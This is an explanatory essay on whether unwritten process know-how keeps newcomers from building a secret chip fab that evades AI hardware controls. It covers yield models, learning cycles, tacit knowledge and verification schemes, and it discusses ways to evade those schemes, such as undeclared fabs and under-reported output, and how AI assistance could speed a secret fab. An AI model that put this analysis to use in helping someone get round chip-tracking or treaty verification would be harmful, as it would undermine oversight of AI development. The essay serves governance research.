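# Tacit process knowledge as a barrier to secret chip fabrication, and whether AI assistance weakens it

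## What is a clandestine fab, and why might know-how stand in its way?

A fab, short for fabrication plant, is a factory that makes computer chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. A clandestine fab is one whose owners hide it from the authorities or treaty partners entitled to know about it. Many other fabs are simply little known. The OECD, which uses commercial databases to help map the world's chip plants, warns that those databases have sometimes recorded investments in Chinese fabs only after the press reported them. Those fabs were not clandestine, because nobody had a right to be told about them.

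The idea matters mostly to people who want to govern artificial intelligence through its hardware. The most capable AI systems run on specialised chips that very few plants can make, so governments could in principle control AI by controlling those plants. This works only if nobody can quickly start another plant in secret. One reason to think nobody could is that making working chips takes a great deal of know-how, some of it secret and some never written down.

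### From wafer to chip

Most of what happens in a fab is a short cycle that repeats many times. Li (2023) describes it in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, an introduction from the Dutch machine maker ASML. One machine deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on a polished wafer, and another covers the film with resist, a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through a plate that carries the pattern for that layer of the chip, and its lenses or mirrors shrink the pattern onto the resist. In the usual type of resist, the light makes the exposed parts soluble, and a developing liquid washes them away. Gases or chemical baths then etch whatever the resist no longer covers. At some layers the fab also dopes the silicon by firing electrically charged atoms into chosen areas to change how well they conduct,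 which creates the tiny switches called transistors. The fab then removes the remaining resist and starts the cycle again with a new film.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and each must line up with the others to within nanometres (billionths of a metre). ASML counts hundreds of steps and Li counts thousands, probably because they define a step differently. Both say that a chip takes three to four months to go from design to production. This slows learning, because a mistake in the first week may not show until somebody tests the finished wafer.

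For that test, fine probes touch each die, the patch of wafer that will become one chip. A diamond saw then cuts the dies apart, and each one goes into a protective package with electrical connections. A wafer of the most common size, 300 mm across, can hold a few dozen large dies or thousands of small ones. The share of dies that work is the yield. (In McKinsey's *Taking the next leap forward in semiconductor yield improvement*, this is "die yield", as distinct from "line yield", the share of wafers that get through the plant without ending up as scrap.)

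One speck of dust can ruin a chip. ASML describes cleanrooms with at most ten particles of 100 to 200 nm in a cubic metre of air and none larger, compared with about 10,000 particles in a clean modern hospital. A fab can buy and measure clean air, but knowing what to do to the wafer is harder. A recipe is the tool settings for one step, such as gas flows, power, pressure, temperature and time. The process flow is the full sequence of steps that turns a blank wafer into chips.

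Having a good recipe for every step does not guarantee a good flow, because each step changes what the later ones receive. If the deposition machine starts to lay down a slightly thicker film, the old etch recipe stops before it reaches the bottom of the film. Running the etch for longer may cut into the layer underneath wherever the film is thin. Making the steps work together is called process integration, and a fab has to redo part of it whenever something upstream changes.

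A generation of chip technology is called a node and is named with a length, such as 180 nm or 2 nm, that is a poor guide to what is on the chip. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* describes these names as commercial labels, noting that neighbouring transistor gates in Intel's 22 nm process sat 90 nm apart. Even two plants at the same node may not be interchangeable. The OECD gives the example of a power-management chip designed for one company's 40 nm process. Another company's 40 nm process, tuned for radio chips, would be of little use for making it. Know-how is therefore more specific than the node names suggest.

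### Why a hidden fab would matter

Many plans for restraining AI rely on the chip supply chain being narrow. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments can realistically track new AI chips because so few facilities produce them. For the same reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather follow chips from the factory onwards than hunt for secret data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends "Plan A", a proposed agreement between the United States and China under which AI chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. All of these plans count chips as they leave known plants, so the count would omit any chips made at an unknown plant.

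Other plans put the control inside the chip. The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) spreads thousands of small circuits across each processor, and each circuit blocks essential operations unless it receives up-to-date authorisation. The most ambitious version is in *Provably safe systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. They want powerful hardware to run only "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a formal mathematical proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. A simple specification might be that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

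The scheme relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Finding one can take an enormous search, but a complete checker for MetaMath, an established proof system, takes only about 300 lines of Python code. An untrusted AI system could therefore write both the program and its proof, and the hardware would check the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a worldwide industry standard for such hardware, with chip plants that refuse to sell GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing) without the safety checks. They compare the result to a law of physics, because a compliant chip would be unable to run a forbidden program, just as a machine cannot run forever without fuel.

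That comparison holds, at best, for chips with the checker built in. A chip from a plant outside the scheme would run whatever its owner loaded onto it. Tegmark and Omohundro list "rogue GPU creation" among the things that physical security requirements must prevent. They would put chip-making equipment under the same cryptographic controls as the chips, but those controls cover only equipment whose makers install them.

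Critics of the proposal have mostly focused on a different problem, which is how to write the safety rules formally. In the comments on Peter McCluskey's review, *Provably Safe AI*, several readers asked how anyone could express a rule such as "do not help terrorists spread viruses" as mathematics, and Omohundro answered that coarse rules would be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. The software side has since progressed. Tegmark (2025), in a talk also titled *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI models succeeded at writing formally verified code 82% of the time in the programming language Dafny and 27% of the time in Lean. Better specifications and proofs would not solve the problem of a hidden fab, however. McCluskey gave the strategy about an even chance of significantly reducing the risk from AI if the world coordinated to require it, and a secret plant would mean that this coordination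 had failed.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) notes that if countries agreed to build only chips with certain governance features, inspectors inside declared fabs could identify chips that lacked them. Anyone who wanted to make chips without those features would then have to do so elsewhere or deceive the inspectors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists undeclared fabs as one way to make AI chips in secret, along with under-reporting the output of a declared fab and running undeclared machines inside one.

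Baker's list also shows that the argument from know-how is weak for states that already have fabs, because they could move their experienced engineers to a secret one. Missing know-how is mainly an obstacle for newcomers, such as a private group, a country without a chip industry, or a country whose industry is several generations behind the chips it wants.

### Simple chips and frontier chips

Making simple chips on an old node is far easier than making frontier AI accelerators, the processors that companies use to train the most capable models. People often conflate these two goals when they argue about hidden fabs.

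Old nodes are still in commercial use. The OECD found that Samsung's contract manufacturing arm, which sells a 3 nm process, also lists 130 nm and 180 nm ones. Li notes that lithography machines use light with a wavelength of up to 365 nm for less complex designs, compared with 13.5 nm for the finest details of the most advanced chips. A newcomer at an old node would be repeating what many companies have already done.

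A frontier accelerator needs much more than a better version of the same plant. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, If Anyone Builds It's notes to a draft treaty, puts most AI chips on the 5 nm family of processes at TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, and estimates that only two or three plants support it. Only ASML makes the machines that produce the 13.5 nm light, known as extreme ultraviolet or EUV. Somebody who secretly made a perfect processor die would still need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce, and an advanced form of packaging that joins memory and processor. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC dominates this packaging too, with no alternative at comparable scale or yield.

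Large numbers of simple chips are currently a poor substitute for a few advanced ones, because they lose much of their nominal power to slow communication and limited memory. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate from Plan A that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, the chips that a cheat needs will be easier to make, and a hidden fab will be more feasible than it is today.

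The know-how differs between the goals as well. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Transferring Skills Getting Harder*, contract chipmakers have staffed new nodes with entirely different teams instead of retraining the engineers who ran the 16 and 14 nm ones. So we can learn little about making accelerators from a hobbyist's working chip on an old node, or about how hard 180 nm would be for a beginner from a leading company's troubles at 2 nm. Barnett's remark that new semiconductor manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature is about inventing a process, and copying one could be much faster.

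The two goals also call for different yields. A company needs a yield that lets it sell its chips at a profit, whereas a secret programme needs only a working yield, one high enough for its purpose. A programme that wants a few hundred simple chips can throw away most of what it makes.

### What a newcomer would lack

Know-how is only one barrier to a clandestine fab, which would also need specialised equipment, materials, a lot of money and a way to escape detection. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes controls on machines and wafers, together with surveillance for new plants. Unlike machines, wafers and plants, know-how can't be stopped at a border or photographed by satellite. If it is hard to obtain, it protects a treaty without anyone having to enforce it, but that protection could disappear with no visible sign if AI makes know-how easy to obtain.

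Explicit knowledge is knowledge that somebody has written down or recorded, such as a recipe or a list of the steps in a flow. Tacit knowledge is held by people and teams who have not fully written it down, or cannot. For example, an engineer may look at a map of failed dies on a wafer and correctly suspect one particular machine, without being able to give a rule that a beginner could apply. Patient interviewing might reveal enough of the engineer's reasoning to write it down, but the feel for handling an unpredictable tool may come only with practice.

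TSMC's attempt to bring its manufacturing to the United States is often used as an example of how hard unwritten knowledge is to transfer. According to DevelopSense's *Tacit knowledge transfer makes the news* (2023), which discusses a column by John Naughton in the *Guardian*, documents alone transferred the knowledge poorly, and the most important factor was having people in the same place, watching how others solved problems. This is a commentary on journalism, and it does not show how much of the trouble came from unwritten knowledge and how much from the ordinary difficulties of building abroad. Still, TSMC had good reason to share its knowledge with its own new plant, and a clandestine newcomer would not get such help.

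A newcomer may lack a given piece of know-how for any of three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

The missing knowledge may be written down but kept secret. Chipmakers guard their recipes and yield data, even from the firms whose chips they make. *A Knowledge Sharing Framework for Fabs, SoC Design Houses and IP Vendors* describes design, manufacturing and testing as separate silos of knowledge, and reports that executives at chip design companies were dissatisfied with the manufacturing data they received. One leaked file could in principle supply this kind of knowledge.

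Chipmaking know-how may exist only in people's heads. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology write in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* that fabs cannot operate at scale without a steady supply of workers with specialised skills and experience. Chipmakers usually recruit such people, or learn from them, through commercial channels that are fairly visible. In a working paper described by Nordqvist (2026) in *Chipmaking expertise crosses borders through suppliers, engineers and investment*, the economist Pinelopi Koujianou Goldberg and three co-authors argue that chipmakers acquire expertise through foreign suppliers, engineers and investors, and that access often depends on deliberate business relationships. A clandestine fab would have to do without those relationships or disguise them.

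Some of the know-how may not exist yet, because it concerns a plant that is not yet running. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that some of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the site, and that a company effectively loses this part when it moves the process elsewhere. They also found that yields rise because people deliberately work to raise them, not as a by-product of making more chips. At the start, this kind of knowledge is neither explicit nor tacit, because no document contains it and no expert brings it from a previous job. The staff have to produce it through learning cycles, in which they change something, run wafers, test them and draw a conclusion.

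A newcomer might try to get all this in three ways. Published or stolen documents could supply what others have written down. Hired experts could bring what they know from other plants, along with practice in running learning cycles. AI assistants are the newest option, and how much they can help is the least settled. They might find recipes in the literature, suggest what an experienced engineer would try next, or help interpret the results of a failed run. The important measure for an assistant is its uplift, meaning how much better people do with it than they would with the documents and experts they could have had anyway.

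## How does know-how turn into working chips?

A fab's know-how can be measured through its yield, the share of dies that work, because engineers who understand their process leave fewer faults on each wafer. The standard measure of these faults is defect density (D), the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre of wafer. A short formula links D to yield and shows why a plant could make small chips quite well yet hardly ever produce a working large one.

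### From defects to yield

Suppose that defects land on a wafer at random, independently of each other, and that one defect anywhere on a die kills it. Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, a set of course notes from Berkeley, works out the yield from these assumptions. A wafer of area W carries D × W defects on average. Any one defect misses a particular die of area A with probability 1 − A/W. The die works only if every defect misses it, and the probability of that is 1 − A/W multiplied by itself D × W times. When the wafer is much larger than the die, the result is very close to

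Y = exp(−A × D)

where Y is the yield. This is the Poisson model, which takes its name from the probability distribution for counts of rare, independent events. A × D is the average number of defects per die. Even when that average is one, 37% of dies escape, because some dies catch two or three defects and others catch none.

The table applies this formula and two others, explained below, to a small die of 0.1 square centimetres and to one of 8 square centimetres, close to the size of the largest AI processor dies.

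| Die area (cm²) | D (per cm²) | Defects per die | Poisson yield | Murphy yield | Negative binomial yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 45% | 47% | 51% |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.03% | 1.6% | 4% |
| 8 | 10 | 80 | effectively 0 | 0.02% | 0.06% |

Cutting D from 1 to 0.1 raises the small die's yield only from 90% to 99%, but it raises the large die's Poisson yield from one die in 3,000 to almost half. A yield percentage is therefore of little use for judging a plant unless the die size is also given. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, made this complaint about press coverage of TSMC in December 2024, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Trial Yield Reportedly Exceeds 60%*.

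### Why clustered defects need other formulas

In the Poisson model, D is the same everywhere, but in real fabs defects cluster. A scratch can leave many defects in one place, and one batch of wafers may be much dirtier than the next. For a given average number of defects, clustering raises the yield, because a second defect on a dead die does no further harm. If a product averages one defect per die and D is uniform, the yield is 37%. If half the wafers have no defects and the other half average two per die, the yield is midway between 100% and 14%, or 57%.

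In 1964 B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs allowed for this by treating D as something that varies. He worked out the Poisson yield for each possible value of D and averaged the results. If the values follow a triangular distribution that starts at zero, peaks at the mean and ends at twice the mean, the average comes to

Y = [(1 − exp(−A × D)) / (A × D)]²

where D is now the mean defect density. The negative binomial model does the same with a more flexible distribution, and gives

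Y = (1 + A × D / α)^(−α)

The extra number, α, describes how clustered the defects are, and a low α means heavy clustering. According to Leachman, the formula nearly matches Murphy's when α is about 5 and is almost the same as Poisson's when α is 10 or more. Engineers have to estimate α from their own plant's data. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Yield Modeling* (2008), a lecture on manufacturing control, gives 1.5 to 2 as typical for memory chips and microprocessors, and the table above uses 2.

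All three formulas give nearly the same yield for small dies in clean plants, but they differ widely for large dies in dirty ones. At one defect per square centimetre, the large die's yield is one in 3,000 under the Poisson model and one in 25 under the negative binomial. Either would be ruinous for a company, but somebody who needed a few dozen chips at any price might accept one in 25. However, typical values of α come from established fabs. Defects in a beginner's plant might be spread evenly instead of clustered, which would bring the yield closer to the Poisson figure.

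The choice of model also affects any published defect density (D), because engineers often calculate D from yield. A fab in which 4% of 8-square-centimetre dies worked would report a D of 1 if it used the negative binomial model with α = 2, and a D of 0.4 if it used the Poisson model. Two companies' figures are comparable only if both calculated them the same way.

### Losses that have nothing to do with random defects

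Random defects are the faults that remain when everything is running as intended. Leachman separates them from systematic faults, which leave a pattern. The pattern may be in time, such as one terrible batch, or in space, such as a ring of dead dies around the edge of every wafer. Some engineers call the spatial patterns "bull's eyes", "doughnuts" and "stalactites". The simplest way to include systematic faults is to multiply the Poisson yield by a second factor, the share of dies that escape them:

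Y = Yₛ × exp(−A × D)

The second factor in this formula does not depend on die size, so shrinking the die does not improve it. If a fab etches every contact hole too shallow, all its chips fail, however small they are and however clean the air. The Poisson formula alone therefore overestimates a beginner's yield, because it counts every chip without a defect as a working chip.

Systematic faults are common even in experienced plants. Leachman and Neil Berglund studied five companies' fabs in 2002 and 2003 and found that systematic losses exceeded random ones for eight of eleven products. The most common systematic loss was edge loss, which Leachman describes as a difficult process integration problem because fixing it means adjusting the lithography, etching, deposition and polishing recipes together. Some companies also reported sudden collapses in yield after seemingly harmless changes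 to their purified water or solvents.

Systematic faults leave patterns that help engineers find their causes. A ring of dead dies suggests uneven film thickness, and a batch that failed after passing through a particular machine points to that machine. Leachman found that fabs can usually make faster progress on these faults than on random ones, which require cleaner equipment or a better process. But engineers tend to fix the faults their instruments detect. One company told the researchers, "We work on the problems that we can see", and inspection machines are better at finding particles than badly formed structures.

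Parametric failures come from measurements that drift out of tolerance, such as lines that are slightly too wide. The chip may not work at all, or it may work correctly but too slowly. In *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, a study of how chipmakers introduce new processes, Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996) say that these errors are more serious in new processes than in mature ones because engineers do not yet understand the settings as well. Parametric failures overlap with systematic ones, since a slightly wrong setting often produces a pattern. They also create the largest difference between working and commercial yield, because a company may be unable to sell a chip that runs at half the intended speed, while a secret programme might still find it useful.

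A fab also loses whole wafers before the final test, for example when somebody drops one, a machine runs the wrong recipe, or a batch goes through the same step twice. These losses lower line yield but not die yield. Appleyard and colleagues report that some manufacturers scrap doubtful wafers early, which lowers line yield but raises the die yield of the remaining wafers.

### How five hundred steps multiply

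A die has to survive every step of fabrication. If each step independently leaves 99.9% of dies unharmed, the yield after 500 steps is 0.999^500, or about 61%. If each step leaves only 99% unharmed, the yield is about 0.7%. An engineer watching a single step would struggle to tell a plant that ruins one die in 1,000 from a plant that ruins one in 100.

This is the Poisson model in another form. Leachman notes that defect densities add up, so D for the whole flow is the sum of each step's contribution, and summing those contributions is equivalent to multiplying the steps' yields. A fab with hundreds of mediocre steps therefore gains almost nothing from perfecting one of them. Making one step flawless in the 99% plant would raise its yield from 0.66% to just under 0.67%. Fixing a single step helps much more when that step is far worse than the rest. If 499 steps succeed 99.9% of the time and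 one succeeds only 10% of the time, repairing that step raises the yield from about 6% to 61%.

A fab that accepts a low yield still has to be very good at every step. To get half its dies through 500 steps, a fab needs an average success rate of 99.86% per step. To get a tenth through, it needs 99.54%, which allows about three times as many failures at each step. Having fewer steps helps more. A simple flow of 100 steps at 99% each would yield 37%, which is one reason a basic chip on an old node is so much easier to make.

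The calculation assumes that steps fail independently, but they often don't. A film that is too thick can spoil the etching and polishing that follow, so a fault in one step may look like three bad steps. The calculation can therefore overstate the difficulty, because a single repair may remove several apparent problems. Linked failures also make the faulty step harder to find.

### Learning cycles

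A new process rarely starts with a good yield, and engineers raise it through learning cycles. Bohn and Lapré, in *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation*, describe hundreds of engineers in each fab constantly running these cycles, because the process is so complex that fabs test every change before making it. While a fab debugs a new process, all of its wafers may be experimental. Later, the experimental share falls to a quota, such as 5%.

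The time this takes depends on how long each learning cycle lasts and what share of the remaining defects it removes. Suppose a new plant starts with a D of 10 and wants to reach 0.1, and each six-week cycle removes 20% of the remaining defects. D is 8 after one cycle and 6.4 after two, and it takes 21 cycles, or about 2.4 years, to reach 0.1. If each cycle removed half of the remaining defects, the plant would need only seven cycles, or 42 weeks.

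The total time is proportional to the length of each cycle. The plant that removes 20% per cycle would need about 1.2 years with three-week cycles, but more than five years if it had to wait three months for each result. It would need two-week cycles to keep up with the plant that removes half every six weeks.

The number of improvement cycles needed also depends on the target. Cutting D from 10 to 1 takes 11 cycles at 20% each, or about 15 months. A maker of the 0.1-square-centimetre die might not need any, because 37% of those dies already escape random defects when D is 10. That maker's difficulty would be getting a process to work at all.

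The constant percentage is a simplification. Engineers may fix the easy problems first and then slow down. But Leachman reports that large faults hide smaller ones, so removing a large fault can reveal problems that engineers could not have worked on before.

Know-how affects both numbers in this model. An engineer who guesses the right cause removes more defects per cycle, and one who knows which measurement to take can finish the cycle sooner. Bohn and Lapré illustrate the second effect with a chip that has 30 layers, each of which takes two days. Engineers think they can correct a fault that arises in layer 10. Testing the fix on fresh wafers and running them to the end would take 60 days. Using ordinary wafers that have just finished layer 9, and treating some of them in the new way, cuts this to 42 days. If the engineers can see the effect by measuring layer 10 directly, they can stop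 there and have an answer in a few days. Chipmakers call this a short-loop experiment, and they add test structures to their wafers to allow such measurements.

The shortcut works only if the engineers understand the fault well enough to know what to measure, and if the change doesn't cause problems in a later layer. Engineers with the weakest understanding of their process are therefore the least able to use it. They can still run wafers through the whole plant and examine the finished chips, but that is slower.

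Money and space matter too. A fab can move urgent wafers to the front of every queue, which roughly halves the wait, but Bohn and Lapré say that even urgent wafers usually take more than a month. Large fabs make up for the delay by running perhaps 50 experiments at once, which a small hidden fab could not do. Appleyard and colleagues describe a memory chipmaker, under the pseudonym Supreme Technologies, whose development plant had at most one each of several critical machines. Queues formed at those machines and lengthened each cycle. The project finished about a year late, though the novelty of the process must also have contributed, since about 90% of its steps were new, compared with a more typical 50 to 55%. A second company developed its processes in a plant that ran up to seven times as many wafers a week, and the higher volume exposed problems that a smaller plant would have missed.

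### Why noise slows learning

At the end of a learning cycle, engineers have to decide whether their change worked. Yields also vary for other reasons, so engineers may adopt a change that did nothing or discard one that helped. Bohn and Lapré, drawing on Bohn's 1995 research on semiconductor plants, describe this as a problem of signal and noise, where the signal is the change's true effect and the noise is all other variation in the results.

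Suppose a fab has a yield of 50% and tries a new recipe that would raise it to 55%, which could be worth a great deal to a company. To detect the difference, the fab has to test about 1,600 dies made with each recipe, or 16 wafers per recipe at 100 dies per wafer. This assumes the usual 5% chance of seeing an effect that isn't there and 20% chance of missing a real one.

This assumes that each die is an independent trial, but dies on the same wafer share its history. If a wafer sat slightly off-centre in one machine, many of its dies may fail together. If the true yield varies between wafers with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the fab needs about 80 wafers per recipe instead of 16. Testing more dies on each wafer would barely help, because most of the noise is between wafers. With a single batch of 24 wafers split into groups of 14 and 10, engineers could reliably detect only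 differences of about 13 points or more.

Differences between wafers are a problem even in leading-edge chip manufacturing. In July, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) covered a report that Intel had only recently overcome them on 18A, its most advanced process in production.

Large improvements are much easier to detect. Telling a yield of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 independent dies per recipe, so noise is less of an obstacle early on, when a single repair may double the yield. Noise becomes a greater obstacle as the fab improves and looks for gains of a point or two, because halving the size of the effect roughly quadruples the number of dies the fab must test. A newcomer who wants only a modest working yield could stop before the most expensive part of this process.

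Good judgement matters more when tests are unreliable. Bohn and Lapré note that in a mature process most proposed changes make things worse. A team that tests many poor ideas on too few wafers will adopt some of them by accident, and each mistake becomes part of the process the team is trying to understand. Strong ideas are more likely to be right and tend to have larger effects, which are easier to detect. Short loops also reduce noise, because measuring a wafer straight after layer 10 excludes the variation that the next 20 layers would add.

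A fab in full production can also record every machine setting and every yield, then look for settings that go with bad results. The sample may be huge and costs almost nothing to collect, but it can mislead. For example, if one machine handles the wafers that have waited longest, it may appear to cause failures that are really due to the wait. Engineers therefore confirm the suspected cause with a controlled test.

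### How fast real fabs have learned

The best-known measurements of fab learning come from Nile Hatch and David Mowery, who used data from a Berkeley survey of chipmakers around the world. They tracked how quickly defect densities fell after new processes moved into manufacturing plants, and tried to explain the differences. According to Appleyard and colleagues, who summarise an earlier version of the work, defect densities fell faster when managers assigned more engineers to experiments and organised problem-solving aimed at parametric faults.

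*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* also reports that companies did better if they had a dedicated development plant, put it close to the manufacturing plant, and installed the same equipment in both. Introducing a new process slowed the improvement of older processes in the same building because it took engineers away from them. Skilled engineers' time was scarce even in large companies. These findings are statistical associations among established firms, and the management practices did not explain all the differences between firms.

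Plants that began with very high defect densities found it hard to catch up with those that began low, especially on the most advanced processes of the time, but there was at least one exception. Appleyard and colleagues estimated how much poor yields added to the cost of a memory chip at eight producers. In the second month of one process, each good chip cost over $1,400 more than the best producer's. An average die cost about $15 before yield losses, so this implies a yield of around 1%. The gap had disappeared by the eleventh month, so a plant can recover quickly from a bad start if its staff know how to fix the problems.

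In Leachman's survey, he and Berglund adjusted each company's yields to a standard die of half a square centimetre and measured how quickly the share of lost dies fell. The average was 4.4% a month at the 350 nm node, 4.0% at 250 nm and 6.5% at 180 nm. Rates varied widely between products, from 2.1% to 12% a month at 180 nm. Even the quickest companies took 16 to 24 months from the first wafers on a new node until they were losing only half their dies.

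In the illustration above, D falls by 20% every six weeks, or about 15% a month, which is optimistic compared with those averages. The comparison is rough because die losses fall more slowly than D when nearly every die is failing. Still, if D fell by only 6.5% a month, getting from 10 to 0.1 would take almost six years.

Defect densities also varied widely between plants at the same node. Two 180 nm products in Leachman's survey had 0.12 and 1.44 defects per square centimetre, possibly in part because one process was more mature. Under the Poisson model, 99% of 0.1-square-centimetre dies would be free of random defects in the cleaner plant, and 87% in the dirtier one. For 8-square-centimetre dies, the figures would be 38% and about one in 100,000.

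Leading companies have recently reported much lower defect densities than a beginner could expect. AnandTech's *Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm* reports that TSMC had reached 0.09 defects per square centimetre on its 7 nm process three quarters after volume production began. TSMC's newer processes have tended to start with even fewer defects. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports that two quarters before mass production, the company's 2 nm process had a lower defect density than its 3, 5 and 7 nm processes had at the same stage. This reverses the trend that Leachman saw between 500 nm and 180 nm, when both starting and mature yields fell with each generation. Companies choose which of these figures to publish, so the published results are probably better than their results overall.

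Intel's next process, 14A, gives some idea of current learning speeds. It reportedly had a defect density (D) of 0.5 in June 2026, and Digital Citizen's *Intel 14A Defect Density Progress Could Point to an Earlier 2028 Launch* gives a target of 0.1 to 0.2 by early 2027. Meeting that target would mean cutting D by roughly 11 to 18% a month, about the same pace as in the illustration. In August, Intel's finance chief said D was falling faster than the company had expected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*.

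The 18A figures are harder to interpret. In November 2025, Intel's John Pitzer said that yields on a new process typically improve by about 7% a month and that 18A was now doing so (HotHardware, *Intel Teases Panther Lake Launch As 18A Chip Yield Update Shows Strength*; TrendForce, *Intel’s Two-Front Push*, 2025). Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, put the yield at 70% a year later. If Pitzer meant seven percentage points a month, the pace can't have lasted, because it would have added 84 points in a year. If he meant a proportional rise and it continued all year, the yield would have been about 31% when he spoke.

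TechSpot reported in July 2026 that analysts at BlueFin thought 18A probably had a defect density near 0.1 per square centimetre, at the better end of the range for mature processes. At that density, the Poisson model predicts a 90% yield for a die of one square centimetre. A 70% yield would require a die of about 3.6 square centimetres, or substantial losses from something other than random defects. The analysts may also have underestimated the defect density.

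All these measurements come from established chipmakers, whose engineers had worked on earlier nodes and already knew much of each new process. A newcomer would probably start with a higher defect density and reduce it less in each cycle, though a newcomer copying an old process would at least know that it can work. How much slower the newcomer would be depends largely on what experienced engineers contribute to each cycle beyond what a beginner could learn from a manual.

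## What do fab engineers know that is not written down?

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher who argued that we know things we cannot tell. Most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how they do it. Polanyi's explanation was that we use details such as the eyes and mouth while attending to the whole face. If we stare at a single detail, it loses its meaning as part of the whole. An engineer who senses that something is wrong with a machine may be using its sounds and readings in the same way.

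### A laser that nobody could build from papers alone

If Polanyi was right, written instructions may be incomplete even when their author holds nothing back. The best-known evidence comes from *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins's study of seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced this gas laser, which worked at atmospheric pressure, in 1970. It cost no more than about £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Success was easy to recognise because the laser either worked or it didn't.

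Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser using only written sources, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned a laboratory that had a working laser, or had gained a member of its staff. One visit was often not enough. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up.

Some of the missing knowledge was secret. Scientists answered a visitor's questions truthfully but did not volunteer anything the visitor hadn't thought to ask. Other details were missing because the builders didn't know what mattered. One laser worked only because of an electrical property of its transformer, then thought insignificant, and it took an experienced Canadian scientist to notice. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined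 very precisely. One recipient found such precision impossible. A second laboratory filed its electrodes roughly into shape, a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

This was a small study of one device, and Collins thought the early articles were mostly attempts to claim priority. A later article included scale drawings and part numbers, and Collins didn't rule out that someone could build the device from papers alone. The study therefore shows that the papers of the time left out a great deal, but not that the missing knowledge was impossible to write down.

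Tacit knowledge can be slow to pass on even in person. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a Moscow group that for about 20 years reported sapphire crystals with exceptionally low losses, so they vibrated for a very long time when struck. The best Western measurements were about eight times worse. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but they couldn't reproduce the result. They succeeded during a third week together in 1999. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

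### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins later decided that these studies had mixed up several things. His *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it remains unspoken.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that somebody could easily explain but hasn't. They may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that anyone else needs it. In a fab, an engineer might know that one furnace runs slightly hot and correct for it out of habit, without telling colleagues.

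Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that we can't describe. Chicago Reference gives the example of balancing on a bicycle. A fab technician may be able to fit a heavy part squarely into a cramped machine but struggle to explain the movements to a beginner.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in that community, as they learn the rules of a language. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can do much of the baking, but they can't judge how far a loaf may fall short before it is unacceptable. Fab engineers share a similar sense of which odd-looking wafers are good enough to continue.

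Collins believes that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but he sees no way to do this for collective knowledge at present. He also says that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational, so a newcomer who asked the right questions could have learned much of it. The barrier in his most famous case was therefore lower than it first appears. But the three kinds look alike to somebody who lacks them, and a newcomer with nobody to ask can't get even the relational kind.

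### What this know-how looks like in a fab

Many fab machines process wafers in several sealed chambers that should be identical but never quite are. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Tool Matching Getting Tougher Across Test & Metrology*, parts have microscopic irregularities and wear differently, so two machines of the same model run the same recipe slightly differently. Engineers adjust the machines until their results agree, which they call matching.

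Chambers are hard to match partly because engineers can't see what is happening at the wafer. According to Semiconductor Digest, a trade magazine, fabs mainly infer a wafer's temperature from the coolant and helium behind it, and estimate the energy of the ions hitting it from electrical measurements outside the chamber. A chamber can be within specification on every measure and still need matching. In another trade magazine, Vogler describes a statistical comparison of two resist-stripping chambers that were supposed to match but gave different results. An MIT thesis on the same type of chamber, *Chamber matching in semiconductor manufacturing using statistical analysis and run-to-run control*, used experiments to model each chamber separately, then traced the differences with sensors and instrumented wafers.

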